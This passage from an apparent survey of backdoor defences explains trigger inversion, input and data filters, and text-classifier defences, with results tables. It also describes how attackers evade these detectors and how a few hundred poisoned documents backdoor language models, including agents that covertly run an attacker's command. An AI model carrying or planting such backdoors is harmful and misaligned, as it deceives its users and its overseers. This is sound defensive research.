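The search has two unknowns. One is a mask m over the features, which marks the ones that the backdoor uses. The other is a trigger function F, a neural network that takes in a clean image and returns one with the trigger. F can bend, tint or repaint an image, and can treat each image differently. For a suspected target t, the defender minimises

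ℓ(t, B((1 − m) · a + m · Δ))

Here a holds the features of clean images, and Δ is the average of the features that A computes from the transformed images F(x). This is the Neural Cleanse formula with features in place of pixels. Three constraints keep the search from finding meaningless answers:

- **‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁.** The transformed image must stay close to the original. Otherwise F could simply paint an object of the target class.
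- **std(m · A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂.** The masked features must take nearly the same values on every transformed image, so that they lie on or near one hyperplane.
- **‖m‖ ≤ τ₃.** The mask may cover only a small part of the features, by default 5%.

The search alternates between improving F and improving m, with a penalty whenever one of them breaks a limit. If the mask and pattern give more than 80% of the clean samples label t, FeatureRE flags the model as backdoored. Because this threshold is fixed, the method does not need most labels to be clean for comparison. When Wang, Mei and colleagues gave every class its own target, FeatureRE classified 18 of 20 models correctly.

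FeatureRE therefore drops the assumption that the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place, but it makes similar assumptions in its place. It assumes that the backdoor uses few features, that those features have the same values each time, and that the image looks much as it did before the trigger was added.

The evaluation used four datasets and, by the paper's count, seven attacks. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 had 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack, and the defender had ten clean images per class. The figures below are the percentage of models each method classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. DeepInspect trains a generative network to produce candidate triggers, and ABS looks for neurons that control a label.

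| Method | Patch (BadNets) | Filter | Warp (WaNet) | Input-specific pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95% | 83% | 78% | 58% |
| DeepInspect | 95% | 60% | 73% | 55% |
| K-arm | 100% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| FeatureRE | 98% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

The older methods do well on the patch but score close to chance on input-specific patterns. FeatureRE's 93% average covers only the four attacks in the table, though it also includes warped MNIST and traffic-sign models. In smaller tests, FeatureRE scored 95% on a wavy-stripe trigger, 85% on a backdoor planted with correctly labelled images, and 90% on invisible per-image patterns in ten ImageNet models.

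To remove a backdoor, the defender flips the sign of the activations that the mask marks. This cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% across models with filter, warp and input-specific triggers, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. I-BAU, a repair method that retrains the network, left an average attack success rate of 7.29% on the same models and reduced accuracy more.

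Work by Xu and colleagues may explain why FeatureRE succeeds against inconspicuous triggers. They note that attacks that are hard to see in the image can stand out more in the model's internal features than a visible patch does. They conjecture that a trigger that changes few pixels must produce a stronger internal signal to override the rest of the picture.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can target its central assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the training loss that mixes the backdoor features with the ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, but clean accuracy also dropped from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the seven-point drop in clean accuracy.

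### What ABS and UNICORN assume instead

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), published in the same year as Neural Cleanse, raises the activation of internal neurons one at a time and looks for any that push the output towards one label regardless of the image. It then reconstructs a trigger that activates those neurons. The trigger does not have to be a patch, which helps to explain the 83% on filters, but the backdoor has to depend on one neuron or a few. Qiu and colleagues found that this is rarely the case. ABS missed one ordinary patch backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data and another when the attacker had made only small changes to the weights. It also failed on the horizontal class backdoors.

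UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose where to apply them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, write a triggered image as

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

The function φ maps the image to another representation, and φ⁻¹ maps it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. Other choices of φ can represent filters, warps, or a trigger that reduces the precision of the colour values. Both φ and φ⁻¹ are neural networks, and the search optimises them together with m and Δ.

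A search with so much freedom could find a transformation that fools any network, so UNICORN requires the masked area to be small in the new representation and the result to look like the original image. It also combines the internal activations that seem to carry the backdoor with the remaining activations from other images, and checks that the network still predicts the target. This check relies on an assumption close to FeatureRE's, that a separable part of the features controls the output.

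In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstructed triggers succeeded 95.60% of the time on average. This figure measures how well the triggers work in models known to have backdoors. It is not a detection rate, because Neural Cleanse finds working triggers in clean models too.

### Which triggers inversion still finds

In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the classic inversion tools are effective against reusable patches but can fail when the trigger is large, spread out or specific to each input. FeatureRE and UNICORN recover many of these harder triggers, though mostly in their developers' own tests and against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

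Newer attacks exploit assumptions that the successor defences still make. One of these, Grond, uses a faint perturbation of the whole image as its trigger. During training, the attacker repeatedly prunes the neurons that respond most to the trigger, which spreads the backdoor through the network instead of leaving it in a few prominent neurons. Xu and colleagues, who built Grond, report that it resists all five model detectors they tested, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN.

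Ma and colleagues tested eleven defences against the horizontal class backdoor, but did not include FeatureRE or UNICORN. Both methods rely on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. A square that works only when the image also shows rain does not do that, so there is good reason to doubt that either method would find it.

All these searches also rely on the list of labels. UNICORN, like Neural Cleanse, repeats the search for every label. FeatureRE's published algorithm goes through pairs of source and target classes, or 1,806 pairs for 43 traffic signs. Two later methods, BTI-DBF and BAN, avoid this repetition. BTI-DBF trains a single generator to change the features that a backdoor would use while preserving the ordinary ones. BAN disturbs the network's weights until a backdoor, if there is one, becomes active.

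Interpreting the result of BTI-DBF requires a list of labels. If its generator has found a backdoor, the network should assign most of the altered images to one class. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a test with a dense pattern over the whole image. The altered images spread almost evenly over the classes, so BTI-DBF had found neither the trigger nor the target class. The paper suggests that BTI-DBF needs the trigger and the ordinary content to occupy separate parts of the image, which is impossible when the pattern covers every pixel.

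## Filtering suspicious inputs and training data

A defender can also filter the inputs a model receives in use, or the examples used to train it, instead of searching the model itself as trigger inversion does. These filters need not reconstruct the trigger, so they work without a formula for its shape. They rely on some other difference between triggered or poisoned examples and ordinary ones.

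### Overlaying the input with other pictures

The backdoored digit network labels any digit with a white square as a 4. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this reliability to detect inputs that carry the trigger. Blending a clean 8 with a picture of a 3 lowers the network's confidence or changes its answer, but if the 8 carries the white square, the network will probably still label it a 4, whichever picture the defender blends in.

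The defender needs some clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. STRIP makes N copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image chosen at random, and runs all the blends through the model. If the model gives blend n the probabilities y₁ to y_M over its M labels, the entropy of that blend is

H_n = − Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and the score of the incoming image is the average over the N blends:

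H = (1/N) Σ H_n

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and at most log₂ M, when all M labels are equally likely. STRIP flags an image if its entropy score is at or below a threshold.

The table uses made-up probabilities for a network with only four labels, 0, 3, 4 and 8, in that order, and three overlays.

| Overlay | Clean 8 | Entropy | 8 with the white square | Entropy |
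|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.24 |
| A 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.01, 0, 0.99, 0 | 0.08 |
| A 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 1.50 | | 0.11 |

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by computing their scores, treating the scores as normally distributed, and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. If clean images scored 1.4 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at about 0.70. The defence would then accept the clean 8 and reject the one with the square.

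Because the formula does not compare labels across blends, a network that confidently gave each blend a different label would also produce a low score. This may explain why STRIP did worst on handwritten digits, where clean images scored only 0.196 on average, compared with 0.97 on CIFAR-10. The threshold for digits therefore had to be very close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case, with 100 overlays per image. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a white square. It missed none of the digits with a heart-shaped trigger, and none of the triggered images in CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. Allowing 3% false alarms reduced the misses for the white square to 0.75%. On traffic signs, ten overlays were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds an ordinary prediction took.

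The trigger's size and location have little effect on STRIP, because it does not search for a region of the image. It separated clean from triggered images without error even when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image at 30% opacity. The margin was narrow, though, with triggered images scoring at most 0.0024 and clean images at least 0.0035.

STRIP does rely on the trigger deciding the output whatever else is in the image, an assumption that later work calls trigger dominance. The assumption fails for triggers that work only on certain classes, because an overlay can introduce features of a class on which the trigger has no effect. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger worked 98.2% of the time on seven source classes, but at most 19.7% of the time on the two other classes they tested. Triggered and clean images had different score distributions,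 but a defender would need examples with the trigger to use this difference. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. The white square that works only in rainy pictures presumably causes the same difficulty, since an overlay can obscure the rain.

An attacker who controls the training data can also train the network to give varied answers to blends of triggered images. In one test, the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered images had similar entropy scores. However, clean images now always scored above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten labels, and a defender could notice this without having seen a triggered image.

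### Cutting out the decisive region

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, also test whether part of an image controls the label, but they first locate the part. SentiNet works as follows:

1. It uses Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining image classifiers, to make a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the predicted label.
2. It makes similar maps for other likely labels and subtracts them. In a photograph of a face with a trigger in the corner, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
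3. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them change to the suspicious label.
4. It pastes the same shape again, now filled with random noise, and records how confident the model is.

SentiNet's last step guards against false alarms from large ordinary objects, which can change another picture's label merely by covering it up. Noise of the same shape would disrupt the model too. A trigger also changes many labels, but noise in its place leaves the model fairly confident. SentiNet uses clean images to set the normal range for both the number of labels changed and the model's confidence under noise, and flags anything outside it.

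SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 images that activated a Trojan Attack backdoor in a face recogniser, and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of clean images. It did worse on a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had poisoned, catching 85% of successful attacks and wrongly flagging 13.1% of clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the detector's coarser heat maps, which include parts of the sign along with the trigger.

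SentiNet also detected more than 98% of successful adversarial patches on a model that nobody had tampered with, so a flagged input does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

A self-driving car cannot just reject a suspicious picture of a road sign, because it still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore repairs every image before classification. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the prediction, replaces that region with a block of neutral colour, and uses a generative network to repaint it from the surrounding picture. Without repainting, the blank region can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%. The defender can train the generative network on clean, unlabelled images.

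In four image classifiers, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. The classifiers then labelled triggered images correctly about as often as a clean model labels clean images. Since the defender does not know which images carry a trigger, Februus also cuts into clean ones. This lowered accuracy by 1.65 percentage points on German traffic signs and by less on the other three datasets. Februus took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image.

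Both methods need the trigger to occupy a compact region, or at most a few separate ones. When Doan and colleagues enlarged a Post-it note trigger on traffic signs, Februus kept blocking the attack, but accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than about 14% of the image. At 25%, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time, but accuracy had dropped to 80.61% because too little of the sign was left to repaint from. A tint, a warp or a faint pattern over the whole picture leaves no separate region for Grad-CAM to find.

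Unlike Februus, SentiNet also needs the trigger to work on other images, because it tests a suspicious region by pasting it onto them. In a face recogniser whose trigger worked on 50 of 170 people, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. It therefore weakens a kind of backdoor that defeats STRIP, though the remaining success rate is far from negligible.

### Splitting each class in two

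A developer who trains a model on collected data can search the data for poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on pictures of stop signs and labelled the pictures as speed limits. The trained network gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it does so because it detects a stop sign and a sticker rather than a speed limit. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's internal features.

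Activation clustering needs no trusted data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender then reduces the activations to ten dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, this separated poisoned from legitimate digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when the same clustering was applied to the raw pixels. The method also separated poisoned from legitimate reviews perfectly for a film-review classifier.

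Since k-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, the defender must also decide whether either group is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poison, one group held about 15% of the examples.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how cleanly the two groups separate. A high score suggests that the class really does consist of two populations.
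- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and asks it to label that group. Legitimate examples mostly get their own label back. Poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from, so the stop signs with stickers become stop signs again.

Reclassification was the most reliable method, but it requires an extra round of training. It identified the poison in a class of warning signs with 30% poison, even though the groups split 71 to 29, much like some clean classes, and the silhouette score was 0.09 with or without poison.

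The defender can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training. On MNIST, continuing training took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each training example a score instead of sorting examples into groups. They also start by training a network on the suspect data and taking the internal features of each class separately. Write R(x) for the feature vector of an example x and R̂ for the average feature vector of its class. Subtracting R̂ from every vector and stacking the results gives a matrix. Its top singular vector, v, is the direction along which the examples of that class vary most. The outlier score of an example is

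τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

This is the squared distance between the example and the class average, measured only along v. A group of poisoned images far from the others increases the variance of the class in that group's direction, so v points roughly towards the group and its members get high scores. The defender chooses an upper limit ε on the number of poisoned examples per class, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from every class, and retrains the network from scratch.

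Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 target class, using a pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In most runs, filtering removed nearly all the poisoned images, and the retrained network gave triggered images the target label about as often as a network trained on clean data did. In one of the less successful runs, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

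The filter also removes many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of these are clean. Clean accuracy barely changed, so losing these images is acceptable on CIFAR-10.

### Why both data filters need labels and a visible share of poison

Both methods compare each example with others that have the same label. A stop sign with a sticker stands out because the attacker has labelled it a speed-limit sign, so it is compared with real speed-limit signs. Without labels, it would be among the other stop signs, and the largest differences in the data would be between ordinary classes.

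Even in labelled data, an attacker can remove the contrast between poisoned and clean features by planting images that look right under their labels and have features similar to the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures against such an attack, with 100 poisoned images in a class of about 800. The defender knew which class to examine and could remove 135 images. In most of the class pairs tested, none of the removed images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found about half of the poisoned images. Guo and colleagues report that poisoned and clean features can also overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. However, Tran and colleagues removed backdoors with single-pixel triggers from the same dataset, so a tiny trigger does not always defeat this kind of filter.

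The required share of poison follows from the mathematics. Let ε now stand for the fraction of a class that is poisoned, μ_D and μ_W for the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, and σ² for an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups, apart from a small fraction of each, if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

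To meet the condition, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison, 24.5σ with 1%, and 245σ with 0.01%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances. The required distance grows as the share of poison falls because the poisoned group adds a term ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When ε is tiny, so is this term, and v follows some natural variation within the class instead.

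The early experiments did not come close to this limit. Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class, and could not plant a working backdoor in their road-sign classifier with 10% or less. Other models need much less poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code, and every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The procedure it describes still goes through the training set one label at a time.

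### When the output is a picture or a long text

STRIP has no direct equivalent for a model that writes long answers. A defender could replace words in a prompt instead of overlaying pictures, as Gao and colleagues suggest. ONION and RAP, two filters for text classifiers, also alter the words of the input. Measuring whether the output has stayed the same is harder.

At each step, a language model produces probabilities over its vocabulary. Low entropy at a single step is ordinary, since after "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on one token whether or not the model has a backdoor. Over a whole answer, a backdoored model could produce its target in different words every time. Some scanners for language models treat an unusual collapse in entropy as a warning sign, but they need a more elaborate test than an average over ten labels.

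Trigger dominance can also fail in generative models, because the target may be only one part of the output. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this for models that generate pictures from text. Some backdoors in these models replace the whole picture, while others change only one patch, one object or the style. For example, a trigger might put an attacker's logo in the corner of every picture. If the defender changes "dog" to "horse" in the prompt, the dog becomes a horse and the logo stays. A filter that looks for an unchanging output would detect a large change and let the prompt through.

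Zhai and colleagues masked one token of a prompt at a time in four backdoored models and recorded how much neuron activity changed, using 500 samples for each measurement. In two models, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt made almost no difference, so the trigger was dominant. In the other two, which had subtler backdoors, masking an ordinary word still changed the activity. Existing filters for text-to-image models rely on the trigger being dominant, and they performed worse on these two models.

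In all four models, masking a trigger token changed the activity more than masking an ordinary one, especially early in the 50 or 100 steps these models usually take to refine random noise into a picture. The researchers' filter, NaviT2I, masks each meaningful word in turn, runs only the first step, and flags the prompt if one word has an unusually large effect. It improved average detection scores by 20% over the best earlier method. It took 7% to 14% of the time needed to draw a picture, whereas earlier filters multiplied generation time by two to five because they drew several complete pictures.

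NaviT2I needs the trigger to be concentrated in a few tokens, although it no longer needs the output to stay the same. A semantic trigger, such as a topic that runs through the whole prompt, may have no single word that stands out. Unlike STRIP, NaviT2I also requires access to the model's internal activity.

A backdoor can also add something like the logo to text. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write whatever program the user asks for but add the same security flaw to each one. Its answers would vary with the request as much as a clean model's, even though the backdoor was active every time.

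### A few hundred documents in a very large corpus

Language models are first pretrained on a huge collection of mostly public text. For some years, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

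The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Further experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond backdoors that produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, even after they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In the language-switching experiment,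 further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a more dangerous target, a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including some poison, and then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the target command.

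With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The success rate rose with model size for both triggers. The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

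Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the attack still succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single training run, and twenty times as much poison gave a lower rate of 0.8%. The result also shows that 250 documents are not always enough, since 2,500 produced only a weak backdoor when the target was a harmful command that had to survive later training.

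Such low rates are a problem for a filter that removes a fixed share of the data. Suppose a defender applied spectral signatures to the text of the 13-billion-parameter model and assumed 5% poison, as in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments. The filter would remove 7.5% of the corpus, or 19.5 billion tokens, to catch 420,000 poisoned tokens. A developer might accept that loss if the filter reliably removed the poison, but nothing guarantees that it would. With so little poison, the averages would have to be roughly 1,900σ apart to meet the method's condition. The top direction would almost certainly reflect an ordinary difference, such as the one between program code and prose, and the filter would discard the most unusual clean documents.

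Matching the share of documents removed to the true amount of poison does not help much. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that removed 375 of them, 1.5 times the 250 that are poisoned, would work only if it ranked nearly all the poisoned documents among the 375 most suspicious. The defender would also have to know in advance how many documents were poisoned.

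An attacker can compensate for a partly successful filter by planting more poisoned documents. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 were too few to create a backdoor, so a filter that caught 150 of 250 might have stopped the attack. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 2,400, or 96%, to leave the same number. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. A filter that looks for strange strings will also miss an ordinary trigger such as a file path.

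Pretraining text has no class labels, so the defender would have to treat the whole corpus as one class or invent categories for it. Both data filters also start by training a model on the suspect data, and spectral signatures then require training it again from scratch. Retraining takes little compute for CIFAR-10, but for a large language model it roughly doubles the compute needed for pretraining.

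Hu and colleagues consider checks on the agent's actions more practical. A system can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work without knowledge of the trigger, but only if the harmful action is recognisable. It is fairly easy to recognise a command that downloads and runs an unknown program, but much harder to spot a subtle flaw in otherwise useful code. The study does not show whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor of that second kind as durably.

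## Defences for text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a passage one of a few labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. An attacker can backdoor it in much the same way as the digit network, by inserting a rare token such as "cf" into some negative training reviews and relabelling them as positive. The classifier then labels almost any review containing "cf" as positive. The target is still one of a few labels, so a defender can search for a trigger one label at a time, as Neural Cleanse does, but text input makes this search difficult.

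Neural Cleanse uses the gradient to find how each pixel should change to make the target label more likely. This does not work directly on text, because a word cannot be changed gradually into "cf". The classifier uses each token's number in the vocabulary to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. Every later step is smooth, but the lookup is not, so the gradient cannot be computed with respect to the token's number and gives no direction for choosing a better token.

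A defender could optimise the embedding itself and then look for the nearest word. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain in *PICCOLO* why this tends to fail in models such as BERT, a language model that developers often turn into a classifier. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers, so nearly all possible embeddings belong to no token. In one backdoored model, the search found an embedding that gave all 20 test sentences the target label, but the nearest word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them.

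### From a mixture of tokens to a real one

DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) solves this by searching over mixtures of tokens and gradually forcing the mixture back to a single token. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, write each unknown token of the trigger as a weighted sum of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

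α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_p e_p

Here e_j is the embedding of token j, and p is the size of the vocabulary, 30,522 for BERT. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A real token is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The search adjusts a score w_j for each token, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ exp(w_k / λ)

The number λ is called the temperature. The table shows its effect on a made-up vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

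| Temperature | Weight of "cf" | Weight of "film" | Weight of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The defender inserts the mixture into some clean texts and measures the cross-entropy loss for the suspected target label, as in Neural Cleanse. The mixture's weights change smoothly, so the defender can use the gradient to guide the search.

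Neither a high nor a low temperature is enough by itself. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures that give every text the target label, even in clean models, because no model has learned what to do with a blend of thousands of tokens. At a low temperature, nearly every result is a real token, but the loss has many steep peaks and dips, and the search gets stuck on tokens that have little effect. DBS therefore starts high and cools down:

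1. It optimises the scores at the current temperature for a fixed number of rounds.
2. If the loss is below a chosen bound, it halves the temperature and continues from the same scores.
3. If the loss is above the bound, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.
4. When every position in the trigger has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound, it records those tokens as a candidate trigger.

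The third step uses the loss to detect when the search has settled on the wrong tokens. A real trigger should have a very small loss, so if the loss is large, the search should go back. Most optimisation problems have no such test for whether a solution is the best overall or only the best one nearby.

DBS fixes the number of trigger tokens beforehand and flags the model if the loss for any label falls below a threshold, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the reconstructed triggers. Shen and colleagues set the threshold using models they already knew to be clean or backdoored, which an ordinary buyer may not have.

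The researchers tested DBS on models from the TrojAI competitions, part of the US programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. Using 20 clean samples per model, DBS correctly classified test models as backdoored or clean in 95.4% of cases for sentiment, 91.6% for finding names in text, and 90.5% for question answering. Each scan took three to ten minutes. The researchers then used the recovered triggers to unlearn the backdoors in 60 models. The average attack success rate fell from 96–100% to 3–9%, depending on the task, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two percentage points.

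An attacker can try to evade the threshold by stopping training on triggered texts before their loss becomes very small. When Shen and colleagues did this, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, close to guessing, but the attack success rate also fell, to around 50%. They concluded that an attacker can hardly have both a reliable trigger and a moderate loss. Later work, described below, casts doubt on this conclusion.

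### Whole words and partial triggers

PICCOLO, from the same research group, also searches over weighted mixtures, but it mixes whole words. The trigger in one TrojAI model was "immensity", which the tokenizer splits into the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method that searched for three separate tokens found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time, while the real trigger always worked. PICCOLO gives "immensity" a single weight, so the search adjusts all three of its tokens together.

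Long triggers cause a different problem, because a search may find only part of one. Liu and colleagues describe a model whose trigger was a string of seven words, including "discern", "commentator" and "belief". No single word or pair from the string had much effect. PICCOLO therefore also measures how much the model relies on the presence of each word that the search considers likely:

1. It inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains a simple linear classifier to detect the word from the model's internal summary of each sentence. The classifier's weights show where in the summary the model records the word.
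2. It varies each number in the summary and measures how far the model's output moves towards the suspected target label.
3. It multiplies the two lists of numbers together, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A large total means that the model records the word in the places that most affect the target label.

The total for "belief", a word in the seven-word trigger, was 193. In a clean model, the largest total for the most likely word was 119. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 170 after looking at results like these, so it is no better justified than the threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse.

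PICCOLO classified 90.7% of 480 sentiment models correctly. Accuracy fell to 76.9% without the test for partial triggers, and to 81.9% with single tokens in place of whole words. The word search depends on a dictionary, which originally held 7,000 common words. When the triggers used words outside it, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. A dictionary of 21,000 words raised this to at least 85% but used more memory.

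### Deleting the word that does not belong

PICCOLO and DBS inspect the model, but a defender can also filter the incoming texts. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for words that do not fit their sentence and deletes them before the text reaches the classifier.

It measures fit by perplexity. A separate language model, GPT-2 in this case, gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity is high when these probabilities are low. If the model gave every token in a sentence a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Write p₀ for the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i for its perplexity without word i. The suspicion score of the word is then

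f_i = p₀ − p_i

A word with a large positive score makes the sentence much less probable. Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie." The table shows invented perplexities for this example, starting with 420 for the full sentence.

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 450 | −30 |
| really | 400 | 20 |
| love | 480 | −60 |
| cf | 60 | 360 |
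| this | 430 | −10 |
| 3D | 395 | 25 |
| movie | 510 | −90 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION deletes only "cf", and the classifier receives an ordinary sentence. The defender uses clean texts to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy. A defender with no clean texts can set the threshold to zero, which in this example would also delete "really" and "3D".

In real reviews, ONION gave the trigger words "mn", "mb" and "tq" scores of 149, 87 and 211. The harmless word "soccer" in another review also scored 87, so any threshold that removed "mb" would have removed "soccer" too. Removing harmless words did little damage, because a review usually contains enough other words to show whether it is positive. Across several attacks, two kinds of classifier and three datasets, ONION reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point.

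ONION was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence. Against a BERT classifier for film reviews, an attack that inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" succeeded every time without a defence and about 76% of the time with ONION. Each word in that sentence fits the words around it, so deleting any one of them does not make the text much more probable.

### Testing whether a prediction holds

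RAP (robustness-aware perturbation) adds a word to the text without changing the rest. Like STRIP, it relies on the trigger dominating the rest of the input. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *RAP* (2021) on a product-review classifier with "cf" as its trigger. The trigger worked 99.56% of the time even when the rest of the text was random words.

The defender first chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam" in a spam filter, because an attacker will probably want the classifier to assign that label. The defender then picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding until adding the word to clean texts with the protected label lowers that label's probability by a moderate amount, for example at least 0.1. The training also limits the drop, because a very disruptive word could override the trigger's effect too.

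When the classifier is in use, the defender runs each text with the protected label through it twice, with and without the added word. Suppose the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.78 for a real positive review, and from 0.99 to 0.98 for a negative review containing "cf". With a threshold of 0.1, RAP accepts the first review because the probability fell by 0.17, and rejects the second because it fell by only 0.01. The defender sets the threshold by measuring the drops on clean texts and choosing a value that only a small share of them, perhaps 1%, fall below.

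RAP needs two predictions per text, whereas ONION computes a perplexity for every word. Yang and colleagues report that RAP also caught more triggered texts than earlier filters on five datasets. However, RAP needs access to the model's embeddings, and the defender has to repeat the preparation for every protected label.

### Triggers with no word to delete

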